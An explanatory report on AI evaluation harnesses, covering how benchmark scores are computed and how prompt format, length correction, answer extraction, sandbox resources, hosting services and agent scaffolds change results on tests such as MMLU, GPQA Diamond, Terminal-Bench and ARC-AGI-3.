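# Evaluation harnesses and trust in AI research results

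## What is an evaluation harness, and how does it produce a score?

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI model. It presents the tasks, runs the model on them, grades the results and records what happened. Harnesses produce nearly every published figure for what a language model can do, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly or of programming tasks it completes. Researchers use these figures to compare models, and companies and governments use them when deciding whether a model is fit for release or needs special rules.

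A fault in the harness and a fault in the model can produce the same number. *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a sample project in which a set of tests returns anomalous numbers during a training run. The engineer has hours to find out whether the cause is the model, the harness, the data or the machines. The job also involves keeping hundreds of tests running on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Suppose the share of coding tasks passed falls from 60% at one checkpoint to 48% at the next. Training may have damaged the model, or an update to the test machines may have left a fifth of the tasks unable to start, which could cause the same drop.

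### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A trial is one attempt by a model at one task, and a transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's outputs and everything returned to it. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt passed. These definitions largely follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, which also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A model that books flights may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

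That model is an agent, meaning it works through many steps and uses tools. A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to supply prompts, carry out its tool calls and feed back the results in a loop. During a trial, the agent works in an isolated computer environment called the sandbox.

Many authors also use "harness", or "agent harness", to mean the scaffold, which is the software that turns a model into an agent. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and places the task environment and the criteria for success outside the harness, whereas an evaluation harness includes both. Using "scaffold" for the agent software avoids the confusion.

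### From a multiple-choice question to a score

Free text is hard to grade because people can express one answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem". Multiple choice avoids this problem by allowing only a few answers. Scoring it still involves many decisions, as shown by Biderman and Schoelkopf's description of the LM Evaluation Harness, which they worked on at the research group EleutherAI.

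The harness first loads the question. A short configuration file gives the dataset's name, the portion to test on, the prompt template, the location of the right answer, the scoring metric and a version number. Whoever writes the file also decides whether to put a few solved examples before each question, and where to take them from.

Next the harness builds the prompt, the text that the model receives. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the possible answers are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen. In the style of MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice questions in 57 subjects, the prompt lists the answers under the letters A to D and the model has to supply a letter. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the harness measures how probable each full answer is as a continuation. A hybrid style shows the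 lettered list but scores the full answers. Researchers have published results using all three styles.

There are two ways to get an answer out of the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the harness can read off the probability of each answer without the model writing anything. For a prompt x and an answer y made of m tokens, it adds up logarithms:

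log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i from 0 to m − 1

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Since each further token can only lower the total, this rule tends to favour short answers. Suppose "oxygen" comes to −2.0 and the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", to −2.4, with the other two far behind. The harness records "oxygen" and marks the question wrong. Many evaluators correct for length by dividing each total by the number of bytes in the answer, which in plain English text is the number of characters. That gives −2.0 / 6 = −0.33 for "oxygen" and −2.4 / 14 = −0.17 for "carbon dioxide", so the harness marks the question right, although the model's output has not changed. Evaluators can also divide by the number of tokens, or subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question, which shows how much the question raised the answer's log-probability.

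The second way is to let the model write a reply and extract the answer from the text. Evaluators often have no alternative, because many companies don't reveal token probabilities to outside users. Someone then has to choose how much randomness to allow in the sampling, where to cut the reply off, and what text pattern the harness should search for. A pattern that matches only "Answer: B" will miss "I'd go with carbon dioxide", even if carbon dioxide is option B. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, outsiders can hardly separate how well a model follows the format from how often it answers correctly.

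Comparing the answer with the key is then simple, but there is more than one way to average the results. The official MMLU script averages over all questions, but an evaluator could equally average within each subject first and then across subjects. If a model scores 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 50% on one with 300, the first method gives 60% and the second 70%. By default, the LM Evaluation Harness also reports a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated score.

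### From a coding task to a score

Evaluating agents requires a more complex harness. In an example task from Anthropic's guide, the agent must repair a login system that can be bypassed by leaving the password field empty. Harbor, an open-source harness for agents, would store such a task as a folder containing an instruction, a specification for the sandbox, a set of tests and a reference solution. Running the reference solution first shows that the task is solvable and that a correct repair passes the tests.

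The harness begins a trial by building the sandbox. In Harbor this is a container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. The task's author chooses the operating system and installed software, and someone has to decide how much memory the container gets and whether it can reach the internet. The tests should not be in the container while the agent works. Copying them into the container's image was a common error in the format that preceded Harbor's, but according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the new format's structure prevents it.

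The harness then starts the scaffold, which the person running the evaluation has chosen, and passes it the instruction. Harbor's reference scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the model a single tool, a terminal, while commercial scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code bring their own tools and prompts. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and the history so far, the model replies with an action, and the scaffold carries it out in the sandbox and adds the result to the history. The model might read the login code, change a line, and run the program. On a long task the history can outgrow what the model can take in, so the scaffold has to shorten it. By default, Terminus-2 starts summarising when there is room for only 8,000 more tokens, according to Harbor's documentation.

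The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the trial reaches a limit someone has set on turns, time or spending. In Terminus-2, the default is a million turns, which is effectively no limit, but the sample configuration in the documentation sets it to 100.

Now the harness runs the tests. The login task requires passing two, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from popular Python projects, also requires that the repair not break anything that worked before. An author who wants more than working code can add graders, such as a model that judges the code's quality, and must then decide whether an attempt has to satisfy all of them or only reach a weighted total. Any such rule can produce a false pass, where the grader accepts a wrong solution, or a false fail, where it rejects a right one. The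 harness saves the transcript with the verdict, so if someone later corrects the grading code, it may be enough to score the saved transcripts again (regrading) without rerunning the agent.

The last step is to combine many trials into one score. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators often run several trials of each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. All three percentages are legitimate scores, but they measure different things. Some trials fail because of the machines or software running the test, and an evaluator can count these infrastructure errors as failures, drop them or run the trials again. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether a run ended normally with something to grade and whether it solved the task, since a run can end normally without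 solving the task or earn credit despite ending abnormally.

### Shared harnesses

Few research groups want to build all of this for every benchmark, and several harnesses are free to use. Their oldest aim is to make models' scores comparable. Minor implementation details often determine a model's score, according to EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs*, so the group built the LM Evaluation Harness to test every model on the same inputs with the same code. EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* reports that the harness has been used in hundreds of papers and by companies such as NVIDIA and Cohere.

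Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM to measure efficiency, bias, toxicity and other properties as well as accuracy. Its home page is titled *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026. Volunteers keep it running, but under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* they don't add features or new leaderboard results.

A test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a dataset, a "solver" and a scorer. The solver can range from a single call to the model to a full scaffold. The institute, a government body, made Inspect public in May 2024 and uses it for many of its tests of the most advanced models. The independent evaluator METR has built its platform on Inspect. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, switched from an in-house framework to Inspect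 after a three-month trial.

Harbor and Princeton's HAL are harnesses for evaluating agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, which is designed to keep the scaffold separate from the benchmark and to track what each run costs. Spreading trials over hundreds of virtual machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The team ran 21,730 trials with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000 and, by reading the logs, found a serious bug in one of the scaffolds, among other things. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the team has since stopped adding models to the leaderboard and turned to measuring agents' reliability.

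Harbor comes from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and is the official harness for its second version. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that connecting m benchmarks to n agents one pair at a time takes m × n pieces of software, whereas connecting each benchmark and agent once to a common format, as Harbor does, takes m + n. For the 80 or so benchmarks and 22 agents that Harbor supported in May 2026, that is about 100 pieces instead of about 1,760.

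### What a score is a score of

In Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench*, the command that starts a run separately specifies the benchmark, the model, the scaffold and the type of sandbox. Changing any of these may change the score. A score therefore measures a model, a scaffold, a benchmark and a harness together (a plain multiple-choice test needs no scaffold). But most conclusions people draw from scores are about the model alone, such as that one model is better than another or that a training method works.

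In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where "harness" again means the scaffold, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people read the same score in three ways. Papers that compare models treat it as a property of the model, surveys of the field's progress treat it as a property of the benchmark, and companies choosing what to deploy treat it as a property of the agent, which is the model and scaffold together. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), likewise treats scores as results of the model and scaffold together. But even this reading assumes that the other test conditions stay the same, so a company that runs the same agent under a tighter time limit may not get the performance that the benchmark measured.

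The obvious remedy is to hold everything except the model fixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does this by running all 14 of its models in one scaffold, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids commercial scaffolds because their scores reflect the product's engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce those scores once the product updates. But a common scaffold can still suit some models better than others, so the ranking strictly holds only under that scaffold. *Claw-Eval* reports that its tool format rejected just 3.3% of the models' tool calls, and that several rival models had fewer rejections than two of the Claude models, which the format might have been suspected of favouring. This is decent evidence against bias in the tool-call format, but other features of the scaffold, such as its rules for recovering from errors, could still help some models more.

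Testing every model under several scaffolds takes more runs, but it shows directly how far the ranking depends on the scaffold. Researchers disagree about how much it does. Zhang, Xu and their co-authors argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Shi and colleagues found the model more influential across 54 benchmarks. However, their eight models ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest then available, so the choice of model could affect scores far more than it would among models of similar ability. The two positions may therefore be compatible.

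## Why can one model get different scores on the same set of questions?

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA-65B had an MMLU score about 15 points lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely downloadable models, than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley published with the test. Hugging Face ran both on eight models, along with a third implementation, Stanford's HELM.

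The three prompts were almost the same. Each gave five worked examples before the question and listed the options under the letters A to D. EleutherAI's version left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The implementations differed more in how they turned the model's output into an answer:

- Berkeley's original code compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and picks the highest. It ignores all other tokens.
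- HELM takes the model's most likely next token, whatever that is, and marks the question right only if the token is the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.35 for "The", 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.08 for D. Berkeley's code picks A and marks the question right. HELM takes "The" as the answer and marks it wrong, although the model may have been about to write "The answer is A". EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, so the wording of the options matters too. Suppose the model gives the text after the letter A a probability of 0.4, because the phrasing is unusual, and the text after B a probability of 0.9. The full answers then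 have probabilities of 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 for B. C and D can't exceed 0.12 and 0.08, so the harness picks B and marks the question wrong.

Hugging Face's results for three of the models were:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

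The original code and HELM give nearly the same scores, probably because five worked examples are enough to make most models reply with a letter. Under EleutherAI's rule, LLaMA-65B lost 15 points and Falcon-40B only 3, which put Falcon ahead. GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7. Guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test, so this model seemed barely better than guessing under the other two rules and slightly better under EleutherAI's. Hugging Face adds that a developer who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly would have concluded that the training had gone wrong if they compared a score from EleutherAI's harness with the published one.

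Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. This made the scores comparable with published ones but didn't settle which rule is best. Hugging Face considered favouring whichever rule gives the highest average score, since it would bring out the most ability, but worried that limiting models to the four answer letters helps weak ones too much.

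### Prompt format and worked examples

Some models can answer a question but fail when they have to answer with a letter. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, without any worked examples. They compared the cloze prompt, which leaves out the list of options, with the MMLU-style prompt, which lists the options and asks for a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the cloze prompt and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, close to the score expected from guessing. Mistral-7B's lead over Falcon-7B was 9.9 points with the cloze prompt and 46.5 points with letters. On MMLU, the team listed the options in both cases and scored either the full answers or the letters. Switching to letters raised Mistral-7B's score from 48.3% to 58.6% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 29.1% to 25.4%.

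The largest gap was on the easier part of ARC, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with the cloze prompt and 26.5% with the lettered prompt. Biderman and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. If that format had been the standard when the model came out, they argue, researchers could plausibly have decided that its training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem. Some developers have also targeted the format itself, training their models to match details of the Open LLM Leaderboard's prompts, such as the characters that separate their parts.

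A single space can change a model's score. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in "Answer:", and many tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. An evaluator can end the prompt with the space and look up the probability of the plain letter, or leave the space out and look up the probability of the letter with a space before it. Published work has done both. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices on 15 models. On MMLU, joining the space to the letter raised every model's score, mostly by less than 2 points, and changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space joined to the letter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, the same change raised Qwen's score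 by more than 11 points. EleutherAI's harness moves such spaces into the answer, according to Biderman and colleagues.

Worked examples and written reasoning also change the score. With the space joined to the letter, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.9% of MMLU questions correctly with no examples, 65.8% with five, and 70.1% when it reasoned in writing before answering. The choice about the space changed the score by 2.5 points with no examples, 1.9 with five, and half a point with written reasoning, which is too little to tell from chance. *Mind the Gap* sensibly attributes this smaller effect to the letter being easy to read off once the model has reasoned its way to an answer.

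Differences of this size can change which of two leading models scores higher. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it reported 90.0% on MMLU, using a method that had the model write out its reasoning, and compared this with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 using five ordinary worked examples. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, point out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with five ordinary examples, which is lower than GPT-4's score.

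### Correcting for length

Scoring full answers by their total log-probability favours short ones, so evaluators often correct for length. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, measured what the usual corrections do. They compared OpenCompass, an open-source harness that scores only the letter, with three ways of scoring full answers: the raw total, the total per token and the total per byte. They gave all the methods the same prompts, without worked examples, so the differences come from the scoring. Some of their results were:

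| Scoring rule | HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B | MedQA, Llama 2 70B | OpenBookQA, Llama 2 70B | OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only (OpenCompass) | 82.3% | 25.1% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| Full answer, raw total | 64.8% | 50.8% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Full answer, per token | 82.8% | 47.1% | 63.6% | 56.2% |
| Full answer, per byte | 83.8% | 47.0% | 60.6% | 57.0% |

No correction for length is right for every test. On HellaSwag, dividing by length raised the score by about 19 points. The right and wrong endings in this test are of similar length, so a preference for short ones can only cause errors, and Pimentel and colleagues found that using the raw total did lead Mistral-7B to pick wrong endings that were too short. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, the same correction lowered the score by nearly 4 points and seemed to introduce a bias of its own.

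Scoring by letter also looks unreliable on MedQA. Under OpenCompass's rule, all four models the team tested got between 22.9% and 25.1%, including Llama 2 70B, which got half the questions right by raw total. Since a large model and one a tenth of its size both scored close to guessing, the method probably isn't picking up their answers. In Pimentel and colleagues' figures for OpenBookQA, a science test, the much smaller Mistral-7B beat Llama 2 70B under OpenCompass, although they write that Llama 2 70B beat the other models throughout.

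Evaluators have sometimes chosen the correction that gave better scores. According to a post by EleutherAI, OpenAI's researchers scored GPT-3 per token on most tests, but on ARC, OpenBookQA and the reading test RACE they compared each answer's probability with and without the question. The only reason they gave was that this improved performance. EleutherAI's harness doesn't report per-token scores, because two models that assign the same probability to every string of text can still get different scores if they split the text into different tokens.

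### Finding the answer in free text

When a model writes out its reply, scoring that accepts only one answer format can push the score below what random guessing would get. The research group Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and requires "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, while a model picking letters at random in the right format would average 25%.

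Mathematics is harder to grade because one number or expression can be written in many forms. The later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard included 1,324 of the most difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. After five worked examples, the model had to write "Final answer is" before its result and "I hope it is correct." after it. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, noticed that this model scored far below the version without instruction training. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model wasn't using the expected sentence, and that without it even a correct answer didn't count. They defended this as the established way to run the test.

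Hugging Face changed its mind months later. Its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures in extracting, interpreting and comparing answers. The old grader missed answers that a model had put in a box, a common way to mark a result in mathematical typesetting. It couldn't interpret percentages, intervals or many matrices. When it did extract an answer, it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3, and "k = 1" as different from 1.

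Math-Verify, the replacement, has a step for each stage. The software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces its documentation, which describes them:

1. It searches the reply with a series of text patterns, starting with the most specific. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first.
2. It cleans up the match, for instance by removing units and repairing malformed fractions, and converts it into an expression for SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra.
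3. It compares this expression with the correct answer, first as text and then mathematically. Two numbers count as equal if they agree to a set precision, and two formulas if their difference simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules.

Math-Verify rejects "1 < x < 2" when the correct answer is the interval (1, 2), but it accepts the interval when the correct answer is the inequality. This asymmetry is deliberate, because otherwise a model asked to solve an inequality could pass by copying it from the question.

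Hugging Face used Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. The gains varied widely because some families of models wrote their answers in ways the old grader couldn't handle. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in boxes. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models taking the lead. In the overall ranking, which includes other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

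Higher scores alone don't prove that a grader has improved, since a careless grader would also pass more answers. Here the listed failures are plainly correct answers that the old grader rejected, so most of the gain is probably real. How strictly to grade formatting depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose software needs answers in a fixed format may want to penalise a model that ignores it, but the leaderboard presented the result as a score for mathematics.

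### How much of the variation comes from the models?

A language model's score can change when the prompt is reworded. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity, which researchers often attribute to the models, comes from the scoring method. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 differently worded prompts, and compared conventional scoring with grading by another language model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts when the team scored it by comparing answer probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with a model as grader.

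The rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. On ARC, the average correlation across all pairs of prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, where the conventional grader already checked for mathematical equivalence, both methods gave 0.96, so code that recognises equivalent answers can produce rankings as steady as those from a model grader.

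For the multiple-choice tests, though, switching from comparing probabilities to using a grading model also meant letting the tested model write a reply, which may explain some of the improvement. The models' answers also varied from prompt to prompt. People checked 50 GPQA Diamond questions that Gemma-2 had answered under all 12 prompts, and it was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of them. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%. An average can hold steady while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues make a good case that scores are more stable than earlier work suggested, but a user could still get a different answer by rewording a question.

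### What has changed since

Most tests of finished models now score what the model writes. HELM switched from comparing token probabilities to scoring the answer letter the model writes, partly because companies such as Anthropic didn't supply the probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities remains more common during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because a model at that stage hasn't yet learned the question-and-answer format. So the problems of 2023 still matter to a lab that tests early checkpoints.

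Having models write out their answers didn't immediately make scores agree. In 2024, Mai and Liang ran MMLU on 25 models with prompts as uniform as possible, and their results differed from the developers' by up to 5 points. All eight models available only through a company's own service scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than the company had reported. Of the 17 with downloadable weights, 13 scored higher than reported. The companies may have chosen favourable settings, or the standard prompts may have suited their models badly. Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

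By 2025 the prompt seemed to matter less, at least for models that reason before they answer. Epoch AI found that four public code libraries running GPQA Diamond differed in prompt wording, required answer format and temperature, the setting for how random the model's choice of words is. Default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone could produce that spread, and Epoch saw similar variation between runs with identical settings. These results rule out effects as large as those of 2023, but not a real difference of a few points.

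Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores also held up. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared the published score with its own. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so for any one model the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points. But a general habit of exaggeration should have shown up in the average, and the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. (The score for Mistral's model came from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.)

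One of Epoch's earlier results shows that this agreement isn't guaranteed. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

GPQA Diamond now has little room for such differences. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent ranking, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model from another company, has 95.3%. The gap is two questions, so two answers that the harness failed to extract could account for it.

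## How much do the computers and the agent software change a score?

The computer that runs the harness has little effect on a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It matters far more for an agent, which installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests inside a sandbox, where a sound plan can fail because the machine has too little memory. An agent's score therefore depends partly on the machine, as well as on the scaffold that carries out the agent's actions and the service that supplies the model's replies.

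### Memory and processing power

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that the company began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed from those on the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

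Anthropic traced the mismatch to how each setup enforced limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs containers has separate settings for a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. Suppose a task's recommended memory is 2 gigabytes, and the agent normally uses 1.8 but briefly needs 2.1 while installing a package. If both settings are 2, the system kills the container and the trial ends, but if the guarantee is 2 and the limit is 6, the agent can continue. The official leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which tolerated such spikes.

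Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit at all. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, scores varied no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time). Beyond that, scores climbed, and with no limit the model scored 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

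At first, extra memory seems to have mainly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway, since most of the agents that hit the strict limit weren't on the way to a correct solution. But between three times the recommended resources and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must come from agents that could solve more tasks with more memory.

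In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. So a tight limit favors methods that use little memory, while a generous one lets heavier methods succeed too. Either can be a sensible test, and a company that plans to run its agents on small, cheap machines may want the tight limit.

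Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. It ran 227 problems 10 times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline.

The 6-point figure compares two extremes. Between strict enforcement and moderately generous limits, Terminal-Bench scores differed by just under 2 points. The 6-point figure also describes one model's score, so it doesn't show how the gap between two models would change. If two rival models both gained 6 points from extra memory, their ranking would stay the same. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Models differ in which method they try first on the bn-fit-modify task, which gives some reason to expect unequal gains.

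Anthropic advises doubting any lead of less than 3 points on a leaderboard of coding agents until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It also recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the hard limit for each task. The hard limit should be high enough to prevent needless crashes but not so high that it raises scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources meets both conditions.

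Sometimes a task can't run at all. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### Time limits and delays

An agent can run out of time because it works slowly or because the service supplying the model's replies is slow. Anthropic reports that time limits affect scores in some configurations. Its staff have also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down under heavy traffic, but they haven't measured either effect. A company that hosts its own model can reserve machines for its evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

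*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds for coding agents. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode had 96 minutes per task while Claude Code had up to ten hours. Nine OpenCode trials ran out of time, and six of those failed. When Liu and Han reran OpenCode with the longer limit, no trial timed out, and the number of passes changed by only one. As with memory, most of the agents that hit the limit were probably failing already. But 96 minutes is fairly generous, and a limit of 10 or 20 minutes could lower the score more.

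### Companies that host the same model

Anyone can download an open model, so many companies, called hosts, sell access to the same one. Epoch AI ran several open models on the science test GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied with the host, though by different amounts. Some hosts refused requests that came too quickly. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. In one case, requests for gpt-oss-120B went to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. The setting for how long the model should reason didn't reach Amazon, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

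Hosts served newer models less well. The problems were noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was recent at the time, than for the established Qwen3. Hosts usually fix such bugs in the weeks or months after a model's release, but evaluators want to publish scores as soon as it comes out.

How much a bad host lowers a score depends partly on how the harness counts failed requests. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly drops to 72% if a tenth of its requests never succeed. For the scores on its public site, Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain, so those scores should vary less between hosts. Liu and Han exclude trials lost to infrastructure errors. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, counts tasks as wrong on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*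 when a model couldn't produce a full set of outputs. Neither retrying nor excluding trials helps when a reply is cut off without an error message, because the harness may score it as the model's real answer.

Even on the same host, the interface used to call a model can change its score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax about tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. MiniMax's model scored 23 points higher through the company's own interface than through Chat Completions, a format that nearly all hosts support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

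### Scaffolds and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

Changing the agent software, or scaffold, can move a score by more than changing the computers usually does. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 57.5% with Terminus-2, Harbor's reference scaffold, and at 64.7% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

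The largest well-documented differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. The ARC Prize report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses features the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of cutting it.

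| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did well at every effort level with the adapter, but its score depended heavily on effort level with the standard scaffold. Higher spending doesn't explain the better results, since the run at maximum effort cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

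OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter. So Fable is about 11 points ahead of Astra on the standard scaffold but about 2 points behind in the *Results* table.

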